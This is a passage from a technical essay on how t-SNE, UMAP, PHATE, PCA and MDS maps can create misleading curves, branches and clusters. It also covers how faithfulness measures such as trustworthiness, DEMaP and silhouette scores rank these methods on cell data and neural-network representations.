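*Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* (Lee and Verleysen, 2011) had already derived the cancellation and presented it as a strength. In many dimensions, irrelevant variation adds a similar amount to every squared distance. A method that tries to match the distances themselves has to reproduce that amount on the map, which has too few dimensions to fit it. SNE and t-SNE don't have to reproduce it, because it cancels out.

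Suppose our two clusters are in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 to every coordinate. This adds about 100 to each squared distance on average, and the added amount varies by only about 2 from pair to pair. The squared distances are now around 101 within clusters and 109 between them, with little overlap. This dataset is nearly the same as the one used above as an example of exaggeration. If the added 100 is noise, t-SNE correctly ignores it and shows the two original clusters. But the noise now determines which points are neighbours inside each cluster, so the arrangement of points within a cluster is meaningless.

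Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. They sampled points from two Gaussian clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances between points became more alike as the dimension increased, but the t-SNE map kept showing the same two clusters.

Whether t-SNE has exaggerated the clusters or recovered them therefore depends on what makes up the constant part of the distances, which the map doesn't show. For cells, much of it may be measurement error, but for a network it is real variation, such as the particular names and wording in each prompt. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model distinguishes two topics may be willing to ignore this variation. But a claim that the topics are far apart in the model has to take it into account, because it may make up most of the distance between any two prompts.

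Near-duplicates can undo the benefit. Lee and Verleysen note that t-SNE can discount a constant added to all squared distances only up to the smallest squared distance from a point to any other. If a document has a near-duplicate in the dataset, this distance is almost zero, and the near-duplicate can receive most of the document's affinity. They propose raising every distance below a threshold to that threshold, which could be the distance to a point's T-th nearest neighbour. Prompt sets built from templates are full of near-duplicates, so it is sensible to remove them before drawing the map.

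## Which branches, paths and loops come from the method?

A smooth curve on a PCA, MDS or PHATE map can look like a process unfolding, such as a network passing through stages of training, even when the data contain no such process. In many such cases the points do have an order, but the distance between two points grows more slowly than the number of places between them. Those distances don't fit on a straight line, so the map shows a curve.

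### The horseshoe

The best-known example is an arch that statisticians call the horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found it in votes from the 2005 US House of Representatives. Using 401 members and 669 votes, they measured the distance d between two members as roughly the share of votes on which the two disagreed. They trusted small distances more than large ones, so they replaced d with 1 − exp(−d), which hardly changes small values and compresses large ones.

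The compression causes the bend. If three members sit at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a left-right scale, compression changes the two short distances to 0.39 each and the long one to 0.63. The short distances add up to 0.79, which is more than the long one, so the points can't lie on a straight line, and the path must turn by about 73 degrees at the middle point.

For members spaced evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, Diaconis and colleagues derived the whole curve. Apart from a constant shift, its two coordinates are approximately

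√0.07 × sin(3.67(x − ½)) and √0.02 × cos(6.39(x − ½))

The second coordinate is high in the middle and low at both ends, although the members differ in only one respect. The first coordinate follows the true order over most of the range but peaks at x = 0.93, so the last 7% of members at each end curl back towards the centre. A reader who ranked members by horizontal position would misplace the most extreme ones.

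The real votes gave two horseshoes, one for each party. A model with two separate groups, each with its own order, reproduces this pattern in three dimensions. The first coordinate separates the groups, and the second and third each order the members of one group.

The order of points along a horseshoe can be informative even though the bend isn't. Diaconis and colleagues compared the order along the curves with ratings that a lobby group had based on 20 of the votes. The order mostly matched the ratings, but the map separated some Republicans with the same rating, such as Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, who had each taken the liberal side three times but never on the same vote.

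### Curves from random walks

Researchers often run PCA on a network's weights saved during training and plot the path they take. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) asked what this plot would look like if the weights moved at random.

When a random walk has far fewer steps than its space has dimensions, any two steps are almost exactly at right angles. If each step has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the squared distance between two points on the walk is about the number of steps between them. After 1,000 steps, the walk is about 31.6 from its start, and the halfway point is about 22.4 from each end, so the lines from the halfway point to the two ends form a nearly right angle. The same is true at the middle point of any three points on the walk, so the walk bends at every scale.

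Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that, for a long walk of n steps, the k-th principal component holds a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance, and that the walk's position along it at step s is proportional to cos(πks/n). The first component holds 61% and the second 15%. A PCA map would therefore keep about three quarters of the variance of a walk that has no preferred direction at all, so a high share of variance is poor evidence that training follows a simple path.

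Plotted against each other, the cosines produce Lissajous curves. The second component against the first is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and the third against the first is an S-shaped curve. The parabola turns at exactly the halfway step, and a viewer could easily mistake this turn for a boundary between two phases of training.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, during 150,000 training steps. They projected the weights onto 30,000 random dimensions to make PCA feasible. Over 1,500 steps from the middle of training, the plots strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was that the first component held more of the variance, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. The resemblance weakened late in training. A simple linear classifier behaved more like a random walk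 with a pull towards a fixed point, and a strong enough pull makes the regular curves disappear.

A random walk and training with real stages can both produce a parabola, so the parabola alone doesn't show which one produced it. A turn well away from the halfway step would rule out a random walk with even steps, but a change in the learning rate could also move the turn. A useful check is to shuffle the changes between successive checkpoints, add them up again in the new order, and repeat the PCA. If the curve looks the same, the original order had little to do with its shape.

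This study concerned weights, but the same geometry applies to representations. If the blocks of a deep language model added random vectors of equal length to the residual stream, one token's path through the model would also be close to a parabola on a PCA map.

### Waves from smooth noise

PCA can also produce oscillations from signals that don't oscillate. This happens when the signals change smoothly over time or space, or when they are shifted copies of one another. Shinn demonstrated this in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), and Dyer and Kording discuss it for neuroscientists in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

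Suppose each row of the table is one noisy signal and each column is a moment in time. If the noise is smooth, neighbouring columns have similar values, and the covariance between two columns depends mainly on the time between them. The principal components of this table are close to sine and cosine waves, with the slowest waves first because smooth signals have most of their variance at low frequencies. If the rows instead contain copies of a single hump, shifted slightly in time, subtracting an early hump from a late one leaves a dip followed by a rise, which looks like one cycle of a wave.

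The formulas that Diaconis and colleagues derived for the horseshoe also cover a simple case of smooth noise. Suppose each recording has length 1 and the correlation between two moments separated by time τ is exp(−τ). The first component is a broad, nearly flat hump that accounts for 74% of the variance. The second swings once from low to high and accounts for 14%, and the third is roughly one full wave and accounts for 4.5%. If we plot the third component against the second, the moments trace an arch.

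The same effect can appear in neural networks, because their representations can vary smoothly with token position, training step or layer. For example, Ning and colleagues found a helix in GPT-2's representations of token position. PCA would produce a similar shape from almost any vectors that change smoothly with position, so the helix is weak evidence of anything more specific than the fact that GPT-2 encodes position.

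Loops need particular care. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations in recordings of neurons, finds rotations even when there are none. They also draw three datasets with identical principal components: a round cloud, a mixture of clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

### What PHATE does to a line

PHATE bends lines for a similar reason. Suppose the data are evenly spaced along a straight line from −1 to 1, and that after t steps the walks from each point x have spread out in the same bell shape, with variance s². The log-probability of ending at point z is then a constant minus (z − x)²/2s². If we expand the square, x appears in only two terms, one proportional to x and one proportional to x². The potential distances therefore fit exactly on a flat map with coordinates proportional to

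(x/√3, x²/2)

This curve is a parabola that turns through 120 degrees from one end to the other. As long as the assumption holds, changing t alters the curve's size but not its shape. Real walks run into the ends of the data, which is partly why the four points in the earlier example bent only about 66 degrees in total. An ordered list of inputs should therefore give an arc on a PHATE map even when its representations lie on a straight line, and Gong's number spirals have to be compared with that arc.

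### Too many steps

If t is too large, PHATE can draw a path where the data have none. When points evenly fill a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, diffusion smooths out differences across the width four times as fast as differences along the length. If the broadest pattern along the length keeps 98% of its strength at each step, the broadest pattern across the width keeps 92%.

| Steps | Left along the length | Left across the width |
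|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 20% |
| 50 | 36% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.03% |

After 100 steps the width has almost vanished, and the map shows a thin, nearly straight path. The plot will usually be scaled to fill the page, so the viewer can't see that the distances have shrunk too. A quick check for this artefact is to redraw the map at a half and a quarter of the chosen t, where the rectangle would regain some of its width.

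### Bridges and separate groups

A few inputs between two clusters can also look like a gradual transition. PHATE gives an isolated point a wide bandwidth, so a single input halfway between two clusters can link to both.

In the earlier example, two groups of 500 points are 167 apart on a PHATE map because one walk in 200 crosses between them. Suppose the data also includes an input whose walks end in either group equally often. Its potential distance from each group is 104. The midpoint between the groups is only 84 from each, so PHATE places the input 62 to one side of it. Other inputs, whose walks end more often in one group than the other, fill in the rest of an arc. On a map of prompts, an arc like this might consist of a handful of questions that mention both topics. A researcher should read the inputs on the arc, then remove them and draw the map again.

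Groups with no links between them can appear to form a loop. If there are four such groups of 500 points each, and the walks have spread evenly within them, every pair of groups is 313 apart. Four equidistant groups don't fit on a flat map, so MDS draws them as the corners of a square. This looks like a ring, but nothing in the data determines which groups are next to each other on it. The distance also depends on group size, and four groups of 100 would be only 163 apart. Each group shrinks to a dot because all its members have the same walk probabilities. A Laplacian eigenmaps plot of mouse brain cells by de Bodt and colleagues shows a similar effect, with major classes of cell collapsing almost to single points.

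### Do the branches mean anything?

Moon and colleagues provide a procedure that automatically marks branch points where the local intrinsic dimension is high. It assumes that most points lie on thin, one-dimensional progressions and spread in more directions where several progressions meet. The procedure correctly found every branch of an artificial tree, but Moon and colleagues warn that the suggested branch points "may not always correspond to real decision points".

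The warning about branches should be stronger for networks than for cells. In a developing embryo, a cell at the base of a branch can become a cell at its tip, but one prompt never turns into another. If generic questions are near neighbours of medical, legal and financial ones, PHATE may draw three branches that meet at the generic questions, even if the model did not derive the three topics from a common origin. The branches also depend on which prompts the researcher wrote. Leaving out the intermediate ones could turn the branches into separate clusters.

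De Bodt and colleagues used PHATE, t-SNE and UMAP to map a language model's vectors for Wikipedia paragraphs, a dataset with many topics and little continuous structure. They found the PHATE map harder to interpret than the other two, on which topics such as video games and mathematics formed clear clusters. The comparison slightly favours UMAP, because the colours on all the maps came from clusters found on the UMAP map. Still, it suggests that PHATE is a poor first choice for a broad collection of texts.

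A researcher can check whether PHATE produces branches from data that have none by reducing the table with PCA, shuffling each column separately, and mapping the result with the same k, α and t. Shuffling keeps the spread of each column but destroys the relationships between columns. If the shuffled data also produce branches, those on the original map need other evidence.

### Paths that t-SNE breaks

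t-SNE makes the opposite mistake. Moon and colleagues tested it on an artificial tree whose true shape they knew, with points spread evenly along each branch in 60 dimensions and Gaussian noise added. t-SNE broke the tree apart and shuffled the pieces around the map. PCA kept the overall layout but couldn't show the finer branches, and PHATE showed both. The test suits PHATE, whose developers built it for data of this shape, but a viewer of the t-SNE map would have had no way to reconstruct the tree.

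Real cells give similar results. De Bodt and colleagues, who include developers of both PHATE and UMAP, mapped 20,300 cells from primate brain organoids (small lumps of brain tissue grown in a dish) sampled over 120 days. PHATE showed a continuous path that followed the age of the sample. UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and did not show the path. A layout with stronger attraction between neighbours showed it again, which fits Böhm and colleagues' finding that attraction brings out continuous structure.

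Points that belong between groups can also end up inside one of them. De Bodt and colleagues note that on t-SNE and UMAP maps of human genotypes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear within one ancestry cluster rather than between the two. A prompt that combines two topics could be misplaced in the same way. A gap on a t-SNE map is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two groups as separate categories. A better test is to look for chains of close neighbours between them in the original space.

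### Paths made from links across epochs

M-PHATE builds some of the continuity into its maps of training by linking each hidden unit to itself across epochs. Gigante and colleagues also ran PHATE and t-SNE on the same network without these links, which helps to show how much the links contribute. The first two rows below give the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map kept. The last row gives the rank correlation between how fast units moved on the map and how fast the validation loss changed.

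| | PHATE, links | PHATE, no links | t-SNE, links | t-SNE, no links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit, other epochs | 95% | 47% | 91% | 96% |
| Other units, same epoch | 26% | 5% | 13% | 6% |
| Correlation with loss | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.04 |

The links doubled the share of neighbours that PHATE kept across epochs. But t-SNE kept 96% without any links, so most of this continuity was already in the activations. Gigante and colleagues say that only the M-PHATE map shows any meaningful evolution of the network. That may be true of the overall picture, since speeds in the t-SNE map were unrelated to the loss, but t-SNE without links was the best at keeping each unit's epochs in their original neighbourhoods.

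In another network, the links could keep a unit's points together even if its responses didn't change continuously. M-PHATE sets the links' bandwidth from the average distance between a unit's responses at different epochs. If every unit's responses were unrelated across epochs, those distances would be large, but so would the bandwidth, and a typical link would still have an affinity of about 0.37.

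So M-PHATE's links partly cause a unit's points to group into one strand. They don't impose the order of the points along the strand, because M-PHATE links every pair of epochs, not only successive ones, and the strength of each link depends on the activations. The links don't impose sudden jumps either. The same reasoning applies to the paths of single images in the maps by Ismalej and colleagues. A researcher could measure the links' effect by shuffling the units' identities at each epoch and redrawing the map, since any strands that remain would come from the links.

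### A loop that survived an intervention

Some loops exist in the representations themselves. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. It found that the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months of the year.

A picture of such a circle is only modest evidence that the model uses it. If the similarity between two days depends only on how many days apart they are, counting around the week, PCA will produce sine and cosine waves, and plotting a sine against the cosine of the same frequency gives a circle. The similarity could simply reflect how often neighbouring days appear together in text, without the model using the circle for anything.

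Engels and colleagues therefore looked for a task in which a circle would be useful. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Answering requires arithmetic that wraps around at the end of the week, as rotation around a circle does. They then moved the part of the model's representation that lay on the circle to the position of a different day and checked whether the answer changed to match.

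This experiment is much stronger evidence than a map because it tests a prediction that could have failed. If the circle were an artefact of PCA, or a by-product that the model didn't use, we wouldn't expect moving a representation around it to change the answer in the predicted way. The experiment also acts on the original representations, so its result doesn't depend on how accurately a two-dimensional plot shows them. The models may also use other information about days, and the experiment covers only this kind of question.

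## How is a map's faithfulness measured, and how does PHATE compare?

Researchers measure a map's faithfulness by checking whether points keep the neighbours they had in the original space, or whether the distances between points keep their order. PHATE does very well on one measure, which its developers designed, and less well on some others, so whether it is the most faithful method depends on the measure.

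### Neighbour recall, trustworthiness and continuity

Neighbour recall is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all n points:

recall = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ Mₖ(i)|

Nₖ(i) is the set of point i's k nearest neighbours in the original space, and Mₖ(i) is the set of its k nearest neighbours on the map. Neighbour recall, given in earlier sections as the percentage of neighbours kept, is the share of Nₖ(i) that is also in Mₖ(i). Placing n points at random gives a recall of k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.1% for ten neighbours among 10,000 points.

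Recall counts every wrong neighbour equally. A point that was 11th nearest and moves into the top ten costs as much as one from the far side of the dataset. Trustworthiness and continuity correct this by using ranks. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in the original space:

trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

Here j runs over the false neighbours of i, and r(i, j) is j's rank by distance from i in the original space. The fraction in front scales the result to between 0 and 1 when k is less than half of n. Continuity penalises lost neighbours, which are close in the original space but not on the map. It has the same formula, except that j runs over the lost neighbours and r(i, j) is j's rank by distance from i on the map.

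Trustworthiness and continuity each miss the errors that the other measures. A map can split a group into pieces and still have high trustworthiness, because the points within each piece are neighbours in the original data. Continuity can be high even when a map places two distant groups on top of each other, because every point still has its original neighbours nearby.

Both scores can also be misleadingly high. On a large dataset, randomly placed points score about 0.5, not 0. With 10,000 points and k = 10, a map on which every neighbour is false still has a trustworthiness of 0.95 if the false neighbours rank 500th nearest, on average, in the original data.

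### Rank correlation of distances

To compare distances, researchers list every pair of points, rank the pairs by distance in the original space and again by distance on the map, and compute Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. With N pairs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (N(N² − 1))

where D is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

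This measure barely reflects how well a map preserves neighbours, because nearly all pairs of points are far apart. Among 10,000 points there are about 50 million pairs, and at most 100,000 of them (0.2%) link a point to one of its ten nearest neighbours. The correlation also depends only on the order of the distances, so a map can stretch a small gap into a large one without changing the correlation, as long as the order stays the same.

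### Three maps of six points

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Six points lie on a line in the original space, in three pairs: A at 0 and 1, B at 10 and 12, and C at 40 and 43. With k = 1, each point's only neighbour is its partner. The table gives the scores for three faulty maps of these points, also drawn on a line.

| Map | Positions on the map | Neighbour recall | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Rank correlation |
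|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C swapped | A: 0, 1; C: 10, 13; B: 40, 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| A and B interleaved | A: 0, 5; B: 1, 7; C: 40, 43 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| A and C interleaved | A: 0, 5; C: 1, 7; B: 40, 43 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

Swapping B and C keeps every pair together, so all three neighbour measures give perfect scores, but the map doesn't show correctly which pairs are far apart. Interleaving A and B gives four of the six points the wrong neighbour, but the correlation is still high because C remains far from both.

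Interleaving A and C breaks up just as many pairs, so recall is the same, but trustworthiness is much lower because the false neighbours come from further away. One C point now sits beside an A point that was originally the farthest point from it.

All these measures use distances in the original space as the ground truth. If massive activations dominate those distances in a language model layer, a map can score highly by reproducing the outliers.

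### DEMaP

Moon and colleagues argue that none of the usual measures is right for judging a visualisation. MDS would be the natural choice if the aim were to preserve all pairwise distances, but its maps of complex data are often unclear. t-SNE already preserves neighbourhoods, but it neglects the overall arrangement. Their data are also noisy, so a method that reproduced the measured distances exactly would also reproduce the noise.

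They therefore introduced DEMaP ("denoised embedding manifold preservation") together with PHATE. It needs simulated data, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Simulate a dataset without noise, and compute the geodesic distances between its points along the nearest-neighbour graph.
2. Add noise to the same data and draw a map from the noisy version.
3. Compute the ordinary straight-line distances between points on the map.
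4. Take the Spearman correlation between the distances from steps 1 and 3.

A method scores well if it removes the noise and places points far apart when they are far apart along the surface. Moon and colleagues explain that distances on the map are measured in straight lines because viewers see those distances, and because geodesic distances on the map wouldn't distinguish a straight path from a curved one.

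For the test, they used a program called Splatter to simulate gene measurements, producing 50 datasets with clusters and 50 with branches. Each simulation had 3,000 cells before any were removed. They then varied four things, with three levels of each:

- the share of simulated molecules that the measurement missed (0%, 50% or 95%);
- the amount of random biological variation between cells;
- the share of cells kept (95%, 50% or 5%);
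- the number of genes kept (17,000, 10,000 or 2,000).

There were 12 conditions for clusters and 12 for branches. With every method on its default settings, PHATE had the highest DEMaP score in 22 of the 24 conditions. UMAP was second overall and had the highest score in two, one of them tied with PHATE.

This is good evidence that PHATE recovers the broad layout of this kind of noisy data. But DEMaP scores maps higher for smoothing away noise and fitting the distances between all pairs, which PHATE was designed to do. t-SNE and UMAP aim to keep neighbours together, which has little effect on DEMaP because it is a correlation over all pairs.

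The 24 comparisons also aren't 24 independent tests, because they all use one simulator, whose parameters Moon and colleagues fitted to their own stem cell data. The default settings may also have put t-SNE at a disadvantage, since programs at the time commonly started with the points in random positions, a practice Kobak and Linderman later criticised.

Moon and colleagues also used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the maps preserved clusters. On average, PHATE did as well as or better than t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. The index measures whether points stay with the right group, not whether they keep their nearest neighbours. PHATE looks much better than the other methods in the paper's picture of an artificial tree, but Moon and colleagues had tuned its settings for that picture to separate the branches more clearly.

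DEMaP is hard to apply to a neural network because there is no noiseless version of the representations. A researcher would have to decide which variation counts as noise. For example, they could write prompts about events on known dates, word each prompt in several ways, and test whether distances on the map follow the dates despite the different wordings. This test assumes that wording is noise, which would be wrong in a study of how models respond to wording.

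### Comparisons on real data

Real data have no noiseless version either, so benchmarks on them compare the map with the measured distances. De Bodt and colleagues scored PCA, MDS, Laplacian eigenmaps, PHATE, t-SNE and UMAP on the Wikipedia paragraphs, the human genotypes and the two sets of brain cells described earlier. They measured local quality by neighbour recall with k = 10 and global quality by the correlation between original and map distances.

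t-SNE had the highest local quality across the four datasets, while PCA and MDS had the highest global quality. PHATE wasn't the best on either measure. It did beat t-SNE and UMAP on global quality for the brain organoids, where the cells follow a continuous path as they develop, and so did Laplacian eigenmaps. De Bodt and colleagues write that the overall pattern agrees with five earlier benchmarks on single cells, including one from 2022 by Huang and colleagues.

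So the ranking changes with the measure, and in each case the winner is a method whose objective resembles the measure.

| Measure | What the map is compared with | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour recall | Nearest neighbours in the measured data | t-SNE |
| Correlation of distances | Straight-line distances in the measured data | PCA and MDS |
| DEMaP | Geodesic distances in noiseless simulated data | PHATE, then UMAP |

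A map can score high on the wrong measure and still be useless. MDS was one of the two best methods for global quality, yet its maps showed the Wikipedia paragraphs as a fuzzy blob and the genotypes as a disc with weakly separated populations. For the genotypes, most of the distance between two people came from variation unrelated to the populations, and MDS preserved that variation. This supports Moon and colleagues' objection to measuring raw distances.

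PHATE is likely to have low neighbour recall because the random walk blurs differences between close points, metric MDS favours long distances, and landmarks blur the detail further. With the default 2,000 landmarks, each would stand for about 240 of the 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, so a paragraph's ten nearest neighbours are hard to pick out.

Some of the neighbours that PHATE loses on noisy data may have been neighbours only because of measurement error. This defence of PHATE is weaker for neural networks, because their activations contain no such error.

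The few results from neural networks are consistent with this. On the hidden units that Gigante and colleagues recorded during training, ordinary PHATE preserved about half as many of each unit's neighbours at other epochs as t-SNE did. The PHATE variant for recurrent networks beat t-SNE in Xie and colleagues' test, but with the help of extra links between time steps and epochs. No comparison of this kind covers the layers of a large language model.

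### The dispute over single-cell maps

Chari and Pachter's disagreement with Lause, Berens and Kobak depends on the choice of measure. Chari and Pachter's elephant-shaped map did as well as t-SNE and UMAP at preserving the distances between cell types and the spread within them.

Lause and colleagues replied that these measures were unsuitable because t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve either property. When they instead measured how well each map preserved neighbours, the elephant-shaped map did far worse than t-SNE and UMAP.

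Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. A t-SNE map is far better than an elephant-shaped map at showing which cells belong together, but hardly better at showing which of two cell types is more similar to a third. Lause and colleagues are right that Chari and Pachter's measures can't establish that the maps are useless in general. But people do read distances and sizes off these maps, and measures of distance and spread are the right way to test whether those readings are reliable.

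De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, add that critics have been harder on maps than on clustering. Clustering also involves subjective choices, and it can distort the data more because it reduces each point to a group label. The comparison is fair, but readers may try to measure the gaps between groups on a map, which they can't do with a list of labels.

The same distinction applies to maps of networks. A claim that a model groups prompts by topic should be checked with a neighbour measure. Gong's reading of the spirals and branches on PHATE maps of words depends on distances and shapes, so high neighbour recall wouldn't be enough to support that reading.

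### Errors in the graph and errors in the drawing

A low score doesn't show where the error arose. Most of these methods first build a neighbour graph and then draw it, and either step can introduce errors. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) tests the graph before the drawing step. The test needs a label for every point, such as the topic of each prompt, and checks whether the graph could produce a map on which each label forms a cluster.

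They use two scores, borrowed from the evaluation of search engines. Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. It falls when links join different groups. Recall, which here concerns labels and isn't the neighbour recall defined above, is

recall = L / (L + missing)

where L is the number of points with the same label that are linked directly to the point. The strict version counts every other point with that label as missing. The lenient version counts one as missing only if no chain of links within the label leads to it. A setting called α mixes the two versions, with 0 for lenient and 1 for strict.

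Van der Hoorn and colleagues demonstrated the scores on three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. They used the affinities from t-SNE as the graph and dropped the weakest ones.

| Perplexity | Precision | Recall, lenient | Recall, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Very low | Very low |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

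At a perplexity of 2, each cluster's graph is in fragments, and t-SNE draws many tiny clusters. Lenient recall already reaches 1 at a perplexity of 5. At 149, most of the link weight joins different clusters, and precision is close to 0.33, the value expected if all points were linked equally. These problems can be detected from the graph without drawing a map.

The scores can also help find a better setting. In a dataset of 19,029 nerve fibres from brain scans, labelled as eight bundles, t-SNE at a perplexity of 30 broke the bundles into pieces. Searching for the best balance of precision and lenient recall gave a perplexity of 606. One bundle needed 1,331 to hold together, but other bundles then began to spread out or move closer together, so no single perplexity suited all eight. This may be relevant to the large datasets in which Yang and colleagues found that t-SNE hid the clusters,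 since they tried perplexities only up to 150.

### Telling an artefact from a real link

Once the graph has been checked, any disagreement between it and the map must come from the drawing. On one UMAP map of the nerve fibres, a small bundle appeared in two parts with another bundle between them. The small bundle's lenient recall was very high, so the graph held nearly all its points in one connected piece. A second run with the same settings drew the bundle whole, so the split was an artefact of the drawing. The two bundles really were close, because some points in one had links to the other. A silhouette score computed on each map was better for the unsplit version but couldn't show which version matched the graph.

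In other cases the problem is the labels. Van der Hoorn and colleagues examined 735 recordings of people performing six activities, with each recording described by 561 numbers. UMAP's graph separated only one activity well, with 97% of that activity's link weight going to its own label. The other five formed two mixed groups, so the graph had about three clusters. Precision rose considerably when the researchers replaced the six labels with three clusters computed in the original space. For a network, a result like this would mean the researcher's categories differ from the groups in the representations, and the map should not be adjusted to hide that difference.

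High precision and recall show that the graph agrees with the labels, not that it faithfully summarises the original space. Low precision may mean either that the groups really overlap or that distances in the original space are a poor guide to similarity. In *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue for the second explanation for handwritten digits, where many nearest-neighbour links join different digits. Their method, LocalMAP, treats a link as false if the points it joins are far apart on the map, so an early drawing error could weaken a real link.

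Van der Hoorn and colleagues tested t-SNE and UMAP but not PHATE, which adds a random walk between building the graph and drawing the map. The walk can carry probability from one group to another through a few stray links, so the precision of the graph alone could be misleading. One could extend the measure to PHATE by computing precision from the t-step probabilities, as the share of each point's walks that end at a point with the same label.

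PHATE users can also separate the two kinds of error without labels by comparing each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, by potential distance and on the map. If the potential distances preserve the original neighbours but the map doesn't, the error comes from MDS, and running MDS in more dimensions may recover those neighbours. If the potential distances don't preserve them, extra dimensions won't help, and the researcher needs to change k, α or t.

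## Can a score be read off a two-dimensional map?

A score computed from map coordinates measures the original data only if the mapping method preserves the property that the score depends on, and t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE often don't. Researchers still use such scores to argue that groups are separate, to choose between methods and to track a network through training.

Two other cluster indices often appear beside the silhouette score. For each pair of clusters, the Davies–Bouldin index divides their combined spread by the distance between their centres. It then averages the largest ratio for each cluster, so lower is better. The Calinski–Harabasz index divides the variance between clusters by the variance within them, with a correction for the numbers of points and clusters, so higher is better. Like the silhouette, both compare how tight the clusters are with how far apart they are.

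| Number taken from the map | What undermines it |
|---|---|
| Silhouette and similar indices | t-SNE and UMAP tighten groups and open gaps that don't follow the original distances. UMAP's `min_dist` also sets the tightness directly. |
| Distance between group centres | In t-SNE and UMAP, it depends heavily on the starting positions. In PHATE, the distance between disconnected groups depends on a small constant in the code. |
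| Number of clusters | A small perplexity or k breaks groups into pieces. In PHATE, a large t merges them. |
| Length of a path | Adaptive bandwidths shrink long steps in sparse regions relative to short steps in dense ones. In PHATE, lengths also shrink as t grows. |
| Area or spread of a group | Adaptive bandwidths remove differences in density, so a tight group and a loose one can cover the same area. |

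Path lengths are especially risky to measure in studies of training. Saving twice as many checkpoints during one stage could make that stage look longer on a t-SNE or UMAP map, even though nothing about the network has changed.

Some of the network studies described earlier relied on scores computed from a map. For example, Ismalej and colleagues used map coordinates to measure attacked images.

### High scores without more information

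A map's silhouette score can reveal little about the data, as a study of heartbeats shows. In *Manifold Learning for Personalized and Label-Free Detection of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, Vazifeh and Fleischer (2025) tested whether t-SNE and UMAP could separate abnormal heartbeats from normal ones without labels. They used 97,117 heartbeats from 40 recordings and described each heartbeat by 256 numbers.

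They found clusters on each map and computed the silhouette score from the map coordinates. They also ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on the maps and on the original 256 numbers, and they report both results for five recordings. The classifier labels a heartbeat normal or abnormal by a vote among the heartbeats closest to it.

| Recording | Silhouette, UMAP | Silhouette, t-SNE | Accuracy, UMAP map | Accuracy, t-SNE map | Accuracy, original data |
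|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 231 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 209 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| 207 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| 102 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

UMAP's silhouette score is about twice t-SNE's in every recording, but the accuracies on the two maps never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. UMAP scores higher because it draws tighter clusters. Vazifeh and Fleischer conclude that UMAP better preserved the structure of the original data, but their trustworthiness scores were higher for t-SNE in all five recordings.

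They also report that classification worked better on the maps than on the original data. The difference was negligible in these five recordings, but it grew when the classifier used more neighbours, and it was large when they mapped all 40 recordings together. So straight-line distance in the original space isn't always the best guide to a label. But t-SNE and UMAP had arranged all the heartbeats before the classifier labelled any of them, so the result doesn't show how well classification on the maps would work for new heartbeats.

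Wang and colleagues ranked 12 methods, including their own, LocalMAP, by the silhouette scores of their maps. They chose this score because it measures how clearly a map separates the clusters. On images of handwritten digits, PCA scored 0.02, PHATE 0.26, t-SNE 0.35, UMAP 0.52 and LocalMAP 0.58.

LocalMAP's design directly raises the score. Late in the run, it multiplies the weight of a link by about 3.5 if the two neighbours are 1 apart on the map, and by about 0.25 if they are 20 apart. It also repeatedly picks pairs of unlinked points that are close together on the map and pushes them apart. Both changes tighten clusters and widen the gaps between them. They are meant to remove false links, and the digits do belong to ten classes. But when Wang and colleagues tested how well a classifier could recover the classes from the maps, LocalMAP did about as well as the other methods.

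One objection to classification as a test is that a classifier can succeed on a map whose clusters look merged or broken to a viewer without labels. That is a good reason to use the silhouette score to measure how readable a map is. But the score doesn't measure how far apart the classes are in the data, so PHATE's low score on the digits isn't evidence that PHATE represents them less faithfully.

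### Clusters found on the map

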